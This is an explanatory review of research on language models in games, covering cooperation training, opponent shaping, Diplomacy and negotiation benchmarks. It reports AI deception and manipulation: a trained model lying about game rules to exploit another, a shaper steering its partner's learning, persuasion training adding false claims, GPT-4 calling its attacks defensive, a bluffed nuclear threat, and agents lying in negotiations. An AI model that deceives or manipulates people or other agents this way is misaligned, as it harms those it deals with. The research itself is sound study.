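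The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and the moves labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a given player. Each player could see all the values and asked for a share, but could not send messages.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, added messages. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins was worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. The players sent each other one message and then each requested a number of coins. If the requests totaled more than ten, the program divided the coins in proportion to the requests.

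Trust-and-Split is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. A player who always asks for everything averages 52.5 against an honest one, who averages 25. Honest play lowers a player's own average by 2.5 points and raises the other player's by 25, so the grim trigger threshold is only 0.1.

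Even at that low cost, the models learned to be greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy score and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before collapsing to it, while Llama and Gemma became greedy right away. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

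The fixed number of rounds is probably not to blame. Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of fixed and random length.

### Giving weight to the partner's gains

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Juan Duque and colleagues had designed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better the player did from that point on than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the player is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term to this rule.

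1. The program plays several copies of a game with the same random events, so that only the players' choices differ.
2. For every turn, it compares each player's later points with the average in the other copies. The difference is that player's advantage.
3. It adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier turns, counting recent ones more heavily.
4. It multiplies this sum by the partner's advantage on the present turn.
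5. It adds the product, scaled by a chosen weight, to the agent's own present advantage. If the total is positive, the action becomes more likely.

In symbols, the total for turn t is

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the partner's advantages, the sum runs over all earlier turns k, β is the chosen weight and γ reduces the influence of distant turns.

The table shows an invented example that uses the prisoner's dilemma values of β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the partner, and defecting has the opposite effects. The sum of earlier advantages is either +2 or −2.

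| Action | Agent has been doing well (+2) | Agent has been doing badly (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4 | −0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4 |
| Defect | +0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | +0.5 + 0.9 = +1.4 |

An agent does well mostly when its partner has been cooperating, and badly when its partner has been defecting. The extra term therefore strengthens cooperation after the partner cooperates and defection after the partner defects, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

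If the weight β is too small, the models turn greedy as before, but if it is too large, they can learn to do badly on purpose, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The method requires the partner's rewards only during training.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B this way eight times for each game, playing it against older versions of itself about half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The table gives average points per round in the other two games. Where the players differ, the first figure is for the player named first.

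| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment model and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment model and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

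The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were models trained on the players' total points. They did almost perfectly with each other and very badly against greedy models, as might be expected when training counts the other player's points as much as the model's own. The Advantage Alignment models lost little to greedy players, but they also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, so their cooperation was partly a response to the threat of retaliation.

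The averages also include failed runs. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 of a possible 50 points in Trust-and-Split. All the successful runs used Qwen2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to write malformed text.

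Telling a model to play tit-for-tat requires no extra training, and it worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule is simple to follow. But it didn't produce reliable cooperation in the splitting games.

### Models trained to exploit

A fixed opponent is a harder test, because it doesn't adapt while the learner looks for its weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to earn points in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of the large one, and the gap in their points kept growing.

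Lying about the rules was part of the trained model's method. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with little reasoning, ended similarly.

When Piche and colleagues repeated the test with their Advantage Alignment models as the fixed opponent, the learner ended up cooperating because these models punished greed. They trained only one kind of learner, though, and a different kind might still find a weakness.

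### Shaping a partner who is still learning

Taking the partner's learning into account doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired an ordinary learner with a "shaper", both based on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model. The learner updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after a series of five games, and its prompt included a running count of the outcomes so far. The shaper could therefore learn which moves would change the learner's behavior in the shaper's favor.

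In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point each per round. A shaper, which is trained to influence how its partner learns, averaged 3.96 points while its partner averaged 0.10. The partner had learned to cooperate with a player who almost always defected, although defecting every time would have guaranteed it at least 1 point a round.

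The shaper's cooperation rate during training suggests how this happened. It first dropped sharply, then stayed level for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally fell slowly towards zero. The result was almost the same whether the partner initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

To test whether shaping could also help both players, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The two players then cooperated in nearly every round. The shaper averaged 5.88 points and the partner 2.86, close to the 3 points the partner received for mutual cooperation, so the inequality comes from the payoff table rather than exploitation.

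With this change the shaper no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because when its partner cooperates it gets 6 for cooperating and only 4 for defecting. Shaping still mattered, since two ordinary learners with the same payoffs ended in mutual defection. But the same method led to exploitation under one reward and cooperation under the other. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' points. Cooperating would then be the shaper's best move whatever the partner did, so the partner would do best by defecting.

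### Teaching preferences by example

Developers can train a model on worked examples of the choices they want instead of rewarding it for results. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with two versions of GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. One version learned to maximise its own expected payoff, while the other learned to give equal weight to that payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it did, a formula that economists base on Kant's ethics.

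Each version learned from only 400 examples, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The table gives cooperation rates, in percent, over six sets of payoffs. The human figures come from 112 subjects in an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

| Player | Moving first | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
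|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 31 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Payoff-maximising version | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral version | 98 | 89 | 6 |

Before the extra training, the cost of cooperating had little effect on GPT-4o's choices. For a player moving second after the other had cooperated, that cost ranged from 5 to 45 points. People cooperated 15% of the time at the highest cost and 50% at the lowest, while GPT-4o cooperated 90% and 98% of the time. Raising the stakes from $0.50 per point to $50 or $5,000 didn't change its choices.

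The payoff-maximising version learned to defect when moving second, which always earns more. But it also always cooperated when moving first, even when defecting had the higher expected payoff. Under the first set of payoffs, its stated beliefs about the partner imply an expected payoff of about 27 points for cooperating first and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this. They had included many games in which cooperating first was best, to distinguish this version from other types of player, and the model may have learned to cooperate first every time.

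The moral version cooperated less in only one of the six sets of payoffs (90, 45, 15 and 10), where its cooperation rate after the other player cooperated fell to 32%. This is the only set that breaks the usual condition that 2R > T + S, and the formula favours defecting there. In the next set (90, 55, 20 and 10), the formula still slightly favours defecting for the second mover, but the model always cooperated.

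Lu and colleagues also had copies of each model act as two competing sellers. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93. The table shows the average prices at the end of three runs with each prompt.

| Model | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Payoff-maximising version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

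Here customers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate, and the moral version was best for them. A seller who followed the formula behind the training examples would charge more than the competitive price, because the formula includes only the seller's own profit, and if both sellers charged the same price, each would earn most at 1.93. Lu and colleagues nevertheless consider the moral version's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. The model may have learned a general idea of moral behavior from the examples instead of the formula.

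### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Outside games, a model's success often depends on an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

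For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

The first number in each table entry is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version. The second is the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other two tasks).

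| Task and model | Flagged before training | Rejection fine-tuning: gain, flagged | Text feedback: gain, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | +0.1, 1.4% | +0.5, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | +6.3, 2.4% | +5.9, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | +2.4, 7.0% | +3.0, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | +4.2, 6.4% | +4.9, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | +5.4, 4.0% | +7.5, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | +2.8, 6.6% | +2.4, 5.5% |

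Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 24–25% for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behavior also became slightly more common, but stayed below 2%.

Some of the false claims were small additions that made a message more specific. A pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing in Quetta reported 80 deaths, where the article gave the toll as at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the facts behind them, so an invented detail could win votes with no penalty for being false.

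The percentages in the abstract look larger because they are relative. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Two of the abstract's three comparisons also combine results from different training runs. In the sales comparison, the 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with text feedback. In the election comparison, the gain came from Llama and the harms came from Qwen.

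### Does winning cause the deception?

El and Zou argue that models become less honest as they get better at competing, but their results only partly support this. Qwen's sales barely rose, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by about half. Llama won more engagement while producing less disinformation. El and Zou report a strong correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case has only three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each of its two trained versions.

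Further training of any kind might make a model less careful. To separate that from the effect of competition, El and Zou could have trained a third version on messages picked at random. If the number of false claims had risen just as much in that version, the audience's preferences wouldn't be the cause.

The smallest increases are also hard to distinguish from noise in the judging. El and Zou ran the judge three times on Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, and in two runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training.

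The judge's labels mostly matched human labels in a check of 20 messages for each type of harm. But a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would be as large as some of the rates in the table. The judge's errors might also change with a model's writing style, which training alters.

Another weakness is that the link to disinformation depends on who the simulated audience is, or at least on how the researchers describe it. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, the models still won more often, and populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. But disinformation didn't rise on average in the campaign statements, and it fell in the social media posts for three of the four trained models.

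Human participants in one comparison preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports the finding that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not the idea that deception caused the gain. The participants didn't buy anything, so they never found out whether a description was false. Real customers can return a product or leave a bad review, so training on profits after returns might produce a more honest model.

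One seller's gain in this contest is always a rival's loss. If both sellers used the same trained model, each would win half the time again, but customers would still hear any false claims the training had added. If training costs money, both sellers would then prefer that neither had trained. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom, but they trained each model only once and didn't let rivals keep adapting to each other, so they haven't shown how far such a race would go.

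### Training to win

Some developers train models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, hoping to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. The only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Qwen3 4B's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no mathematics problems.

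*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 29 families of games, most of them written by a language model. On a different set of 13 benchmarks, the same model's average score rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after learning from a larger model's play, and to 64.9% after playing against itself.

Neither set of benchmarks measures cooperation. Liu and colleagues score their models' play by win rates and leave cooperative games to future work. This gap matters because both projects include negotiation, where a trade can benefit both sides if they value things differently. A reward for winning depends only on who comes out ahead, so a model trained on it could learn to refuse a good deal because the other side gains more.

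The model might instead keep what it learned about contests separate from how it behaves elsewhere. Li and Shirado suspected that reasoning techniques first developed for poker make models greedy. SPIRAL's models learned partly from poker, so having them play a public goods game before and after training would test that suspicion fairly directly.

### From small models to commercial ones

Piche and colleagues show that ordinary training on its own points can stop a language model from cooperating, but not that commercial training does. Most of the models in these experiments have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on little besides the task they measured. According to Liu and colleagues, much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses problems with checkable answers. A mathematics problem has no second player whose loss could raise the model's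 score, so the derivative at the start of this section doesn't apply. Affonso found that many large recent models cooperate widely in repeated games, so commercial training evidently doesn't always produce defectors.

The results apply more directly to companies that adapt a model for their own use. Lu and colleagues changed how GPT-4o plays using 400 examples and a service that OpenAI sells. A business that trained a model on its own sales records could unintentionally cause a similar change. OpenAI's system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

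Training the small Qwen model to exploit GPT-5 nano took only about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in fees. Someone who wanted to exploit a company's negotiating agent could train against the public model behind it for about the same price. Piche and colleagues kept GPT-5 nano's reasoning low and didn't test whether more would have protected it. Updating a company's agent regularly would give an attacker less time to find its weaknesses. But if the updates came from the agent's own negotiations, its partners could influence what it learned, as they could with Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner.

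## What a benchmark counts as playing well

A benchmark that counts wins can rank a constant defector above tit-for-tat, even though two tit-for-tat players score much more against each other than two constant defectors do. The table shows the results when each strategy plays ten rounds against the other and ten against a copy of itself, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Total points | Matches won |
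|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 | 24 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat has more points than the defector, even though the defector has the only win. Tit-for-tat can at best draw a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent.

A ranking by points depends on who else enters. If a share x of the opponents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages 9 + 21x points a match and a defector averages 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat is ahead when x is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that share, a defector would also rank first by points.

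### Paying players to disarm

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players run the European powers of the early twentieth century and compete for 34 territories called supply centers. The first to hold 18 wins, so players can only succeed at one another's expense. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that cooperation can benefit everyone. Each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centers minus its military units. The game ends without a winner after a fixed number of years, usually ten in the paper's experiments. Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible.

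A country with five centers and five units earns nothing that year. If it disbands all its units, it earns 5 points but can no longer stop a neighbor from taking its centers. The countries get the best joint result if they divide the unclaimed centers peacefully in the first year and disband all their units that winter. Six countries then earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns 4.

Disarming can be rational even for selfish players. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, mutual disarmament is a Nash equilibrium if the others will seize the centers of anyone who cheats. The exception is disarming with two years left, because a country that kept its army could then take undefended centers too late for the others to respond. The earlier the players disarm, the more they all earn.

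Mukobi and colleagues score a group of players using Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' scores instead of adding them. Two players with 5 points each have a Nash welfare of 25, while players with 9 and 1 have a Nash welfare of 9, although both pairs total 10 points. If six countries earn 5 points a year and one earns nothing, the product is zero. They then take the seventh root of the product to return it to the scale of a single player's yearly score, where full disarmament is worth about 4.8.

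When the same model played all seven countries, GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a player that moved at random, but many of the other models didn't. The models are from 2023, and each played only five games because a game usually took more than three million tokens. The results have no human baseline, since the variant has no community of skilled players.

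The change of rules did affect how models played. Players took centers from one another much more often under the standard rules than in the welfare games. In standard games, GPT-4 proposed attacks on third countries and described its own aggressive moves as defensive. It never considered attacking anyone in the five welfare games that the researchers read closely.

### Adding a defector to the test

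GPT-4's peaceful record came from games against itself, where no player tried to exploit the others. Mukobi and colleagues therefore built an exploiter. It starts by playing like GPT-4, and once the others have largely disarmed, or after three years, it switches to a program trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy. When it holds more than ten centers, or two years remain, it disarms and collects welfare points. The exploitability score is how many more points the exploiter earns than the same country would have earned by cooperating throughout.

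A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The models it exploited left their centers undefended, kept disarming beside an obviously hostile neighbor and didn't organize a joint response. The researchers call these models' messages "extremely dovish and credulous" because the models kept crediting the attacker with peaceful motives long after the attacks began.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a cooperation score needs this second test. The table covers ten rounds against an opponent that knows the strategy it faces.

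| Strategy | Score against its own copy | Most an opponent can score against it | Opponent's gain from exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat score the same when each plays a copy of itself, even though one is much easier to exploit. An opponent can exploit the unconditional cooperator in every round, but can gain only 2 extra points against tit-for-tat, by defecting in the last round. Exploitability alone is no better as a score, since it ranks the constant defector first. To sustain cooperation among strangers, a strategy has to score well against copies of itself and be hard to exploit.

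Exploitability is harder to measure in a complicated game because nobody knows the best way to exploit a given player, so the gain made by any one exploiter is only a lower bound. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well than the trained program. If they had relied on that attempt alone, their agents would have looked harder to exploit than they were. The published score could also be too high, because it is the largest gain among five countries and each country played the exploiter only once, so a lucky game would raise it.

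The exploiter does badly when everyone uses it. Groups of seven exploiters had lower Nash welfare than groups of GPT-4 players.

### When peace counts as a draw

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two models fight over a small map where each sees only what is near its own units and buildings. A model can win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, or by getting the other side to accept an ultimatum. A win earns 3 points, and a loss or mutual destruction earns 0. If the models agree on peace, the match ends at once and each gets 1 point.

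Fifteen recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches. Nuclear strikes decided 46 of them, tanks four, and ultimatums three, and one ended in peace. The models made 14 peace offers and accepted one.

The scoring discourages peace, so this is not a good measure of how warlike the models are. A win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1. A player with probability p of winning can expect 3p points from fighting on, so it should accept peace only if p is below 1/3. No match ended in mutual destruction or ran out of time, so the two players' chances of winning add up to about 1 and can't both be below 1/3. Two players who judged the position correctly would never agree to make peace. If a draw earned 2 points instead, both would prefer peace whenever each had between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning.

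Ricci makes a similar point about the refusals, calling them rational for a player whose attack is on track. He also thinks the prompt pushes models to seek victory and plausibly contributes to the lopsided results. The prompt's opening sentence names the nuclear and military routes to victory, and peace appears only as a way to "force a draw". He describes the ranking as preliminary because each model played between three and 15 matches against different opponents.

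The one peace agreement shows how odd the incentives are. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a working launch site and 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed for a bomb. It claimed to have all 25 and threatened to launch unless GLM 5.2 accepted a draw. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, agreed. By the benchmark's scoring, GLM 5.2 did well to get a point and DeepSeek probably gave up a win, but most people would think better of a leader who used such an advantage to end a war.

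Payne's nuclear simulation is similar, since territory alone decides who wins. Running the same matches with a higher reward for peace would be a simple check on either design. If the models still refused peace, the scoring could no longer explain their refusals.

### Different strategies with the same score

Even under a good scoring rule, very different behavior can produce the same score. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests that examines how a model's cooperation changes with its partner. In one test, models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against generous and extortionate scripted partners, like those that de Melo and colleagues used.

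Jung and colleagues subtract the model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. A player who reciprocates should have a large positive difference. Always cooperating and always defecting both give a difference of zero, so the measure has to be read together with the overall cooperation rate. A second measure compares the model's cooperation rates after mutual cooperation and after it was exploited.

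| Model | Generous minus extortionate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +33 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +2 |
| Average of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | −3 |

The first three are reasoning models. Llama cooperated 28 points more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance" and contrast it with the short-sighted play of the reasoning models. The contrast is based on five small models, and Olmo hardly distinguished between partners. The larger commercial models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment cooperated 73 points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, so neither label fits them well.

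Qwen's written reasoning early in a 30-round game was short-sighted. It calculated that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game, Qwen's difference between partners rose from 53 to 80 points. The reminder contained no new information about the rules, so Qwen could evidently reciprocate already and had been maximizing its score for each round instead of for the whole game. The same reminder didn't help Llama.

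People and models can also get similar scores while playing differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in bargaining games with more than two players. Groups of people and groups of models gained about the same amount in total, but the models made more conservative trades. A benchmark that reported only the total would not show this difference.

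### Scoring risky choices by their total benefit

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) score models on how well their choices serve both parties together. They had GPT-5.1 turn descriptions of AI risks from a public database into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

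Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario once, with no communication between the sides. On average, 61% of their choices gave the two sides the highest possible combined payoff. The table gives this percentage for some of the models. In Chicken, each side does best by holding firm while the other backs down, and both do worst if neither backs down.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
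|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 71 | 79 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| Average of all 15 | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score, but one does poorly in stag hunts and the other in prisoner's dilemmas. The tiny Llama 3.2 3B outscored GPT-5.2 by 9 points, which suggests that a high score doesn't require much strategic ability. A model that always picked the option that sounds more responsible would probably do well too.

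The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can be exploited. The scenarios last one round, so a model can't learn about the other side or respond to a betrayal. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models with each other, the score fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Mukobi and colleagues found the same weakness in Diplomacy, though no player in this benchmark was deliberately trying to exploit the others.

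Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken by about 11 percentage points. When models saw only the payoffs, they defected in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Many experiments show models only a table of payoffs, so they may underestimate how much the same models would cooperate in a realistic situation.

Cobben and colleagues also added new rules to the prompts for six models to try to improve the results. The five rules allowed messages before the choice, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, payments between the players, and a trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side. All five raised the average score, from a gain of 3 points for contracts to 31 points for the mediator, which raised the score from 62% to about 93%. Some of the mediator's gain may come from models just following its recommendation.

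In Chicken, two of these changes made collisions more common. Neither side backed down in 6% of the original games, 26% of games with messages and 38% of games with contracts. A model that expects the other side to back down does best by holding firm, so the two collide when both expect this. A rule that helps in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore make another kind of conflict more dangerous.

### Loyal agents that fail their users

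The adviser to the defence minister has two jobs that are easy to confuse. It should pursue what the minister wants and be able to reach an arrangement with the rival's adviser that leaves both countries better off. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call failures at the first job problems of control and failures at the second problems of cooperation.

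In the example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beach road, but congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. The table shows one car's payoffs.

| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | 3 | 6 |
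| Take the beach road | 2 | 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does. If both cars are perfectly loyal to their passengers, they will both take it and get 3 each. If they took turns on the beach road instead, each would average 4, but they lack a way to make and keep that agreement. Making either car more loyal wouldn't help, because each is already loyal and reasons correctly about its own choice.

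Now suppose that one passenger prefers the scenery but the car takes the motorway anyway. This is a control problem, and good coordination with the other car doesn't solve it, because two agents could cooperate flawlessly towards something neither user wanted.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that poor cooperation between agents can leave their users with close to the worst total available. In the games they construct, every agent shares its user's goals and responds perfectly to the others, yet the only equilibrium produces that total. They measure goals and ability separately, both for how well each agent serves its user and for how well the agents cooperate. In small random games, raising any of these four measures improved the users' average result.

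Their work also implies that a benchmark can't tell how well agents would do alone by watching them only together, or the reverse. A test in which a model plays only with a copy of itself therefore leaves out part of what a user needs to know.

Loyalty also requires knowing what the user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees after a short chat with each of them. When the agents ranked ten books for their users, they put 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and much less because they traded badly.

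### The case for scoring the individual

Individual scores are still useful. In an auction or a lawsuit over a fixed sum, the two sides may have little to gain together, so it is reasonable to judge an agent by its wins or money. Users also want agents that stand up for them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) points out that agents differ widely in bargaining skill, which gives anyone who delegates a negotiation a reason to want a strong one.

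A joint score, which adds both sides' gains, doesn't measure how well either side haggles over a price. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 and a seller will accept no less than $60. Any price in between benefits both, and their gains always add up to $40. At $70, for example, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10. The joint score therefore shows only whether they made a deal. An agent that pays $98 scores as well as one that pays $62, even though the person it is buying for gains $2 instead of $38.

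Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, combine the two kinds of score. They ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, in which neither side knew the other's price limit. They count three things as success: never accepting a price beyond one's own limit, getting a large share of the gains, and reaching agreement. In some negotiations, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right result was no deal.

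Yale University, where most of the team works, publicized the study again in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats Yale's description of the study as an answer to which system comes out ahead. The more interesting result in the April paper is that the model with the largest share of the gains also closed the most deals. It opened with an ambitious price and then conceded gradually. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

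So a buyer can drive a hard bargain without reducing the joint result. If it starts low and raises its offers gradually, it can pay little to a seller with a low limit and still reach the price that another seller needs. But Bergemann and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained smaller models. Learning from examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought back the deals but reduced the models' share.

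They can also conflict when finished models are compared. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the newer model, GPT-5.2, got worse results for its own side as a buyer.

| Buyer's model | Buyer's average profit | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $2,782 | $1,699 |
| GPT-5.2 | $2,059 | $2,823 |

The buyer's figures account for the 15% of negotiations in which GPT-4o mini failed to reach a deal and the 12% in which it accepted irrational terms. If the seller's figures do too, the two sides together made about $400 more with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would score higher on a benchmark of joint profit, but a company choosing a purchasing agent would prefer GPT-4o mini. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, GPT-5.2 may have had a control problem, unless its user cared about fairness or wanted to keep the supplier.

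A joint score also requires someone to decide how much each player's interests count. Suppose one outcome in a game of Chicken gives both players 2 points, another gives them 3 and 1, and the lowest possible payoff is 0. The two outcomes have the same total, but the first gives the worse-off player more. The first also has higher Nash welfare, which here is the product of the payoffs (4 versus 3). Cobben and colleagues report that these three standards pick the same outcomes in 90% of their scenarios and disagree only in Chicken, so the choice matters little for their results.

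Deciding what a point is worth to each person is harder. A deal might be worth $10 to one user and $1,000 to another. If their agents each rate it on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximize the sum, they treat the two users' stakes as equal. Using dollars instead would favor whoever has more money. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even fully loyal, capable and cooperative agents are guaranteed to reach the best total for their users only if they weight the users' interests in the same proportions as that total does. Otherwise, they can guarantee only an outcome in which no user could do better without another doing worse. An individual score avoids this problem because it ignores everyone else's outcomes.

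In practice, a ruthless agent may not even get the best individual results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share for themselves. According to MIT Sloan, the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations, and many entrants had assumed that a hard-nosed bot would do best.

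Profits also don't show how an agent earned them. *PieArena* (2026) ranks models by their results in negotiations but separately records how often they lie. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while models from xAI, the developer of Grok, lied much less. But Grok 4.1 Fast almost never cooperated in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas. The same developer's models can therefore look like the best or the worst partners, depending on whether a benchmark measures honesty or cooperation.
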